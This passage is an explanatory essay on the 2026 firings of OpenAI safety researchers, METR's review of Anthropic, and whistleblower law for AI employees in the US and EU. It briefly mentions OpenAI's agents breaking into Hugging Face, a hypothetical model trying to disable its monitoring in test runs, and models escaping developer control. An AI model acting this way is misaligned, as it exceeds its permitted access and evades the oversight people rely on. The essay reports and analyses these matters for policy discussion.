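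OpenAI gave the investigators only six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), and people criticised the company for granting so little time and access. The investigators themselves called their work "brief". On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access.

In a November review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report understated how much its AI R&D had accelerated. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published separately on 5 November, drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters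 for safety because faster research leaves less time to find out what is wrong with each model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be right, but withholding the evidence means that readers must take METR's word for much of its assessment, and that an Anthropic employee who thought METR had been too lenient could not cite the relevant pages.

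Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares on the stock market, METR said publicly that the company had got something important wrong. Anthropic tolerated this, but that may show little about how it would handle more damaging criticism, since investors may be pleased to hear that a company's research is going faster than it admitted. A finding that its next model was too dangerous to sell would be a harder test.

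### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had been its technical contact for METR's investigation. It also fired Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation too, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their roles.

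The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design improved its performance but made its reasoning steps harder for people to see. Free Press Journal, summarising an account in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

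OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and found that some of the chats had used disappearing messages. Such messages look suspicious to an investigator, but privacy-minded people use them for ordinary conversations too. The company also had reason to be nervous because someone had been arrested weeks earlier over the alleged bugging of an executive meeting room.

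According to the Journal, the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible and open to outside scrutiny. The article about Astra concerned the same issue. This gave them a motive to leak, but it would also have made them obvious suspects if someone else had done it. They deny being the source.

Each reported being given a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that she had needed the inbox for recruiting and had later asked the IT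 department to remove her access, but that it never did.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that they addressed it to the board-level Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI. They asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and protect open discussion. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work.

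OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and still planned to bring in evaluators. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The two sides agree on what OpenAI should do next and agree that it fired the three after looking into how they handled information, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

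| Question | OpenAI's answer | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the company fire them? | They broke rules on sensitive information more than once | They put safety first or worked with outsiders, and OpenAI used a pretext |
| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | No, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |
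| Did contact with METR cost Korbak his job? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Yes, according to what OpenAI told him |
| Should colleagues be afraid? | No, because it does not punish people for raising concerns | They already are |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specifics. Nolan notes that Bloomberg had earlier reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If the three did pass that on, even a company that welcomed criticism might have fired them. Balesni invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect people's privacy or avoid a lawsuit, but privacy is a weaker reason when the people involved are asking for the details.

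On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it would not dismiss people who share safety information. They complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the break-in. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions.

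In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) had already concluded that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch's job is helping AI whistleblowers, so he presumably meets more employees with grievances than without.

### Real violations and selective punishment

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose half of a company's employees have at some point broken a rule on sensitive information, perhaps by keeping access to an inbox they no longer needed or describing a project to a friend. If the security team investigates only the ten most outspoken critics, it will find about five who broke a rule. The company could then truthfully say that it fired five people for breaking its rules, although they would have kept their jobs if they had been quieter.

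Even proof that the three broke a rule would not settle the dispute. It would be more useful to compare them with employees who did the same things but had never annoyed anyone. Wang's dismissal was ordinary if OpenAI usually fires people who fail to give up access to an executive's email, but it needs another explanation if the company usually sends them a reminder.

The leak inquiry offers an innocent reason for looking at these three. A security team tracing an article about Astra would start with people who knew about the design and talked to outsiders, and that includes safety researchers who work with evaluators, whatever their opinions. But an old inbox permission seems to have little to do with Astra. If Wang's account of the stated reason is complete, the inquiry had widened from finding a leak to finding violations of any kind, which is consistent with selective punishment.

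Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up, according to the three researchers' letter. In July OpenAI officially endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the means to do that, so the company evidently didn't regard her opinion as forbidden. The dispute seems to have been over who may tell outsiders what. A company can encourage open talk about extinction while closely guarding details of its models. Unfortunately, outsiders need those details to judge whether the talk is justified.

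However, in several cases an employee raised an unwelcome concern and OpenAI then cited misconduct of another kind. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Aschenbrenner's case and the October dismissals followed the same pattern.

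That pattern would look much the same if the company were honest. A company that fires someone will usually cite a broken rule, whether or not it is punishing a critic. Safety staff routinely raise concerns as part of their job, so nearly all of those who are dismissed, for whatever reason, will have raised one recently. If a typical safety researcher raises a serious concern every three months, about a third of those dismissed will have raised one within the previous month by chance alone.

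Colleagues don't know any better than outsiders why the three were dismissed, but they still have to decide how to behave. An engineer who thinks there is even a 20% chance that Korbak was fired for talking to METR may well stop talking to METR. The dismissals can silence people even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, and vague accusations add to this effect because employees can't tell which conversations are safe. Publishing the rule each of the three is accused of breaking would at least show other employees what is prohibited.

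### Taking the concern out of the door

Many people leave before it comes to a dismissal. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on preventing long-term disaster from AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) listed the two after Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and William Saunders in a series of departures that year.

When OpenAI created the team in 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In *OpenAI*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, summarises Leike's complaint that the team was severely short of resources and that the company had become increasingly hostile to safety. The shortage kept the team from running enough experiments, without anyone having to refute its worries or forbid it to discuss them. Leaders who deny a team computing power may be responding to commercial pressure,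 or they may think its research isn't very good, and an outsider can't tell which from the budget.

OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Its leaders also said they were not yet sure when more capable models would be safe enough to release, and that it was fine "if that pushes out release timelines", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. If the Times report is accurate, the executives who answered the two employees' emails before the break-in at Hugging Face prioritized the timeline.

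Public departures continued in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week of each other in February. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

### The disputes nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to publish. The news doesn't cover a manager who listens to a worried engineer and delays a launch by two weeks, or an engineer who accepts a settlement and leaves quietly. Two hypothetical companies show how misleading the public cases can be.

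| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a serious concern | 200 | 200 |
| Employees who raise it | 180 | 40 |
| Concerns the company resolves | 150 | 10 |
| Concerns the employee drops | 25 | 25 |
| Disputes that become public | 5 | 5 |

If Company A resolved 75% of its employees' concerns and Company B resolved only 5%, a newspaper reader could still see five ugly disputes at each. A third company might have no public disputes because its staff were too frightened to speak out.

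It is hard to tell why OpenAI has had so many public quarrels. The company may treat critics worse than its rivals do, but it also gets more press attention than most, and many of its former employees have been free to criticise it since May 2024. Google is much larger and probably has many more internal arguments than newspapers have reported.

Companies could make the comparison fairer by reporting each year how many safety concerns employees raised, how long replies took and how many concerns changed a decision. They could also report how many of the employees who raised concerns still worked there a year later, compared with colleagues in similar jobs. An outside auditor could check the figures against company records without naming any employees.

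## What whistleblower law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. Whistleblower laws limit this by forbidding employers to punish someone for reporting certain things to certain people. A worried engineer is therefore protected only if the law covers both what they report and whom they tell.

Older whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when they come from government employees. Private-sector employees are generally protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as forged invoices. An engineer who thinks the company is building its next model too fast usually isn't protected for saying so, because moving too fast is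 not a crime.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The AI employees' open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was an attempt to fill this gap. It had 13 signatories and the endorsement of the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The signatories expected AI to bring great benefits, but listed dangers ranging from worse inequality to human extinction. In a passage that the Institute for Law & AI quotes, they called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

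They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to report concerns
- to let employees criticise the company over risk, both to regulators and in public
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed

The fourth request went furthest, because it would have let an employee who had tried the hotline without success publish internal documents. The employee would presumably have decided whether the other routes had failed. Companies could also have withdrawn any of these commitments later. Legislators have since turned parts of the first three requests into law, but no American statute or bill discussed below grants the fourth.

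### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the law that month in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet that threshold, though newer models have probably brought others under it.

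Any employee of these companies can report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 widened what they can report by creating new duties for companies. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test it had promised to run can now report that as a violation.

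California's *SB 53* protects only a "covered employee" for reporting a danger when nobody has broken a law. It defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that could mean a large share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security, or just a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to attack new models to find weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

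There must also be a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A fall in share value does not count as damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

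Human extinction would easily meet the threshold of 50 deaths, but it is harder for an employee who fears it to show that the danger is specific and foreseeable, since competent people disagree about whether it exists at all. For smaller, better-documented dangers, the threshold is harder to meet. An OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face could have described exactly what might go wrong, but would have struggled to argue that it would cost $1 billion. The employee would have needed to show that the same weakness could lead to something much worse.

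A covered employee may take the concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list, and members of Congress might not count as a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and give their directors a quarterly report, which must be withheld from any director accused in it.

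An employee can use SB 53's internal reporting channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry has no claim under this part of the law if the company works out who sent the report and retaliates. Identifying the sender may not be difficult when only eight people saw the test result, and nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops a company from trying.

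An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask the court for an order stopping it while the case continues. The burden of proof is especially helpful to employees. Suppose a researcher reports a danger to the attorney general, and a month later the company fires her for keeping confidential files on her own laptop. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company then needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her anyway, which will be hard to produce if colleagues who did the same thing only got a reminder.

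The state's own penalty is much weaker. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per act of retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

### New York and Illinois

New York first passed broader protections and then dropped them. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected contractors and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version she signed in March 2026 has no whistleblower section, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment, but Davis Polk, a law firm, agrees that the final act lacks these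 protections.)

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects contractors, and it covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law and only one person is at risk. A contractor who tests models in Manhattan may therefore have better protection than one who does the same job in San Francisco.

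Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that it includes whistleblower protections and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, covers the same kinds of employees and dangers as California's law. But it omits California's rule on the burden of proof and creates no private right to sue, so an employee might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

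Illinois requires independent safety audits, which California does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own plans. Enforcement there depends on press reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from insiders.

### The federal bill and the attempt to override the states

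The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger doesn't threaten a minimum number of deaths. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss among those who could receive the report.

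Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the remedies the Act would provide. An employee could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court, and win back the job with double back pay and damages. These rights could not be waived by an employment contract or arbitration clause.

Double back pay may not cover the losses of people whose wealth is mostly in shares. Leila, the invented engineer from an earlier section, has $2 million in unvested shares. If her salary were $300,000 and she spent a year out of work, double back pay would come to $600,000, less than a third of the equity she had lost. Getting her job back might restore the shares, but she would be working for the people who fired her. How much she recovered would depend largely on whether the court counted lost equity as damages.

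Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could also fail to protect evaluators who test models under contract and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second omission would matter because the states have written most of the rules that a frontier AI company could break.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, despite support from 22 whistleblower and AI groups. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December.

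The federal government might override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for possible lawsuits against states over their AI laws, and the White House has since urged Congress to override them. A House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December. SB 53 was still in effect in November, when Singer, Bateman and colleagues published advice on how California should carry it out (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

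Congress could override the state laws and protect whistleblowers in exchange. In a letter opposing that trade, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups argued that insiders would have less reason to trust enforcement, because what they reported would no longer break any law. This objection is strong against a bill that protects only reports of violations, but weaker against Grassley's, which also covers dangers that break no law. Even then, an official who received a report of such a danger might have no power to act on it.

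### The European directive

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. An employee in Paris who thinks the company has ignored such a risk can therefore report a breach of the law, while a colleague in San Francisco with the same concern might have no legal breach to report.

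The EU Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, shareholders and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which California's SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's omission could matter in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI.

The directive can also protect someone who goes public. The person must normally have reported the breach to an authority first and seen no proper action within three months, or sometimes six. People can go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority would not deal with the breach properly. This comes close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, except that a court can check whether the other routes had failed. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, and it would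 be of little use to someone who works in California.

### Securities rules and secrecy agreements

American securities law restricts secrecy agreements to protect investors. Under a 2011 rule, nobody may impede a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

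In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. If the agreements contained those terms, they could have broken the rule even if OpenAI never sued anyone, because such a clause can by itself discourage people from reporting. Grassley makes the same point about AI companies generally in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

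A company that misleads investors about a danger may be committing fraud, which the SEC can pursue even though it has no mandate to prevent human extinction. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has therefore given its employees another way to report concerns. An employee who believes that the company's filings hide a known risk can go to the SEC. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million, while SB 53 offers no reward.

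### Three employees

Three hypothetical employees of a large AI company in California illustrate the limits of the protection. Ingrid, who works in marketing, finds that the company has published a safety report describing a test that never took place, and she tells the state attorney general. Paul, an engineer, tells a journalist that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. Yusuf, a safety researcher, sends internal test records to an outside evaluator because he thinks his managers have misread them.

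| Employee | California law now | Proposed federal bill | EU directive, if the job were in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | Protects her | Doubtful if only state law forbids the false statement | Protects her if she reports a breach of the AI Act to the right authority |
| Paul | Does not protect him | Does not protect him | Probably does not protect him |
| Yusuf | Does not protect him | Probably does not protect him | Probably does not protect him |

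Ingrid has the easiest case. She does not need to be a covered employee, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. She needs only reasonable cause to think the report is false, not proof.

Paul has gone to someone who is not on the list, and he has not described a specific danger from his own employer's work. He could have a stronger claim to protection if he told the attorney general that the next model is likely to escape the company's control and explained why, provided his job makes him a covered employee. But he wanted to make a different claim, that five companies are each behaving lawfully and are together heading for disaster. No whistleblower law was written to cover that kind of claim.

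Yusuf's case depends on what the company has allowed him to share. If sharing those records is part of his job, he needs no whistleblower law unless the company disputes that. OpenAI and a researcher it fired in October 2026 disagree in this way about what the researcher's contact with METR involved. If Yusuf did not have permission to share the records, SB 53 does not protect him, because an evaluator is neither a government authority nor his manager. He could lawfully have sent the same records to the attorney general if he reasonably believed they revealed a catastrophic danger, though the evaluator would probably have understood them better.

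The evaluator is also at risk, because SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. The company could end the contract because the evaluator reported what Yusuf sent or helped the government investigate it.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of how a model evaded monitoring could help another model do the same. Details of a company's servers could help a foreign government steal its model, and a rival could save months of work by learning how the company trained it.

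Leaks can also mislead people. Suppose a model tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 test runs. A leaked file containing only those three would look alarming. The company could correct the impression by publishing the other 997, but doing so might reveal which safeguards work and which don't.

SB 53 reflects much of this argument. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials who pass a report on must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Anthropic has a great deal to protect and evidently still found these rights acceptable.

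Critics of secrecy can reply that companies also choose what to reveal. A company that publishes the 997 uneventful runs and omits the other three misleads people just as badly, and it has more money to spend on publicity. The dangers of leaking are a reason to restrict who receives a report, but they do not justify stopping employees from showing the full records to an official who can keep them confidential.

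That reply works only if the official can act on the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make the companies change course. Both need more technical expertise. If a covered employee reports a real danger and nothing happens, the argument for keeping quiet becomes much weaker, but SB 53 still doesn't explicitly protect an American employee who then goes to the press.

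There is no official count yet of how often employees have used the new rights. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, with names and company secrets removed. A low number of reports could mean that few people have seen anything dangerous, or that few trust the process. The fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied are not encouraging, because rewards seem to have brought employees forward but stronger legal protection did not.

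## Whether money also leads people to overstate the risk, and how to weigh interested speakers

A whistleblower who could collect 30% of a penalty has a reason both to speak up and to exaggerate. Some critics think people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also have a financial reason to exaggerate. If they are right, Upton Sinclair's remark about salaries applies to safety researchers with grants as well as to engineers with shares.

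### How a warning could pay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the debate to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from competition. He also counted professional safety researchers as bootleggers, writing, "They are paid to be doomers".

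In October 2023, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

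Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on testing. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $100 billion. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited SB 53 to developers of very large models. Overstating the risk could also benefit a company without any regulation, because a chief executive who warns that the next model might escape human control is also telling investors that it will be extraordinarily capable.

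David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that they were free to do so by themselves. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

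Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). It would have been odd for Anthropic to do this, because Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives two months before it sold shares to the public. He also left with none of those shares.

Critics have made a similar charge against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. It pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. The critics argue that if the two announced that the danger was small, donations would stop and both would need new jobs.

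Defenders of the two reply that this is not much money by the standards of the AI industry. Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could presumably earn more by going back. Yudkowsky says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so he could afford to change his mind. He also points out that he has changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for faster AI, that safety might need work first. In the early 2020s he gave up hope that technical safety research would be finished in time.

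These replies are fairly good when applied to two well-known people, but weaker when applied to a junior researcher whose other option is a university post at a quarter of the pay.

The charge that money leads people to overstate AI risk is most convincing as a claim about bias rather than lying. Someone whose job is to warn about AI can be biased in judging evidence, just as someone who sells it can. In the experiments on role-playing lawyers and debaters, people drifted towards the side they had to argue. Selection also works in this direction, since donors who fear AI hire researchers who fear it.

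In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes what he says. But Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that the company already uses. He also observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." That is a reasonable point about priorities, although someone who thinks the most careful company should stay ahead would also want it to raise money.

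The people who make the charge have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng has invested in them too, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away when he defended open-source AI. A financial interest doesn't refute a person's argument, whether the person is Amodei or one of his critics.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

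The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened on 12 September. That day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter from July, as a sign that the plan began earlier. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

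A slowdown could be profitable for AI companies. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year on training models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $40 billion, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind. A company that made the cut alone would save the same amount but might lose its customers. The same prisoner's dilemma makes it hard to slow down for either safety or profit, and an agreement would solve both problems. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can quote this as an admission of a commercial motive, while supporters can argue that companies wouldn't slow down on any other terms.

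But an agreement among four companies would not work well as a cartel if Meta and the Chinese laboratories kept going, because those rivals could catch up and take the customers. The four companies also conducted the supposed conspiracy in public, on a personal website and on X. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. A court would have to decide whether that exchange amounts to an agreement.

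The case cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, because any cartel the companies formed to deal with the threat could be legal or illegal whether or not the threat is real. The plaintiffs' own lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

President Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulations that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect of such rules, greed is an unlikely reason for a company to request them. Some rules would enrich the leading companies and others would ruin them, so anyone who accuses these companies of self-interest needs to specify which rule they mean.

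### What technology executives said and paid for

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down fear of AI, which they would have had little reason to do if such fear were generally good for business. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven that year. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a technology giant who had said explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity.

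Zuckerberg seems to have thought that talk of AI risk was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone it down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

A critic can answer that the tech giants already had customers, and that fear is more useful to a start-up looking for investors and recruits. Altman's record fits this to some extent. He spoke bluntly about extinction in 2015, when he was co-founding OpenAI. In November 2023, when the company was famous, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 blog post, he mentioned disruption to the labour market but not extinction. He may have used fear while it helped him and dropped it when regulation became the bigger threat. He may also have become more hopeful after seeing how ChatGPT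 behaved.

Several companies changed their public positions in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Axios reported that OpenAI paused training its models. In September, Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." The table uses the positions Huamani (2026) collected that month in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* and adds a possible commercial motive for each.

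| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | How it could serve the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down together, with outside evaluators inside each company | A company in the lead keeps its lead |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down somewhat, under common federal requirements | It restores trust after the break-in |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Pace development, but don't let a handful of companies control it | Microsoft gets a say over its suppliers |
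| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should make its own models safe | A company that is behind can catch up |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No new laws or regulations | A race sells more chips |

Anyone can think of a selfish reason for almost any position on AI, so finding one is weak evidence that it was the real reason. If Zuckerberg had called for a slowdown, critics could have said that he wanted to hold the leaders back until Meta caught up.

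A company's signature on a safety accord also reveals little about what it believes, because companies that disagree about the danger can accept the same promises. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies at the meeting included Anthropic and OpenAI, but also Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier.

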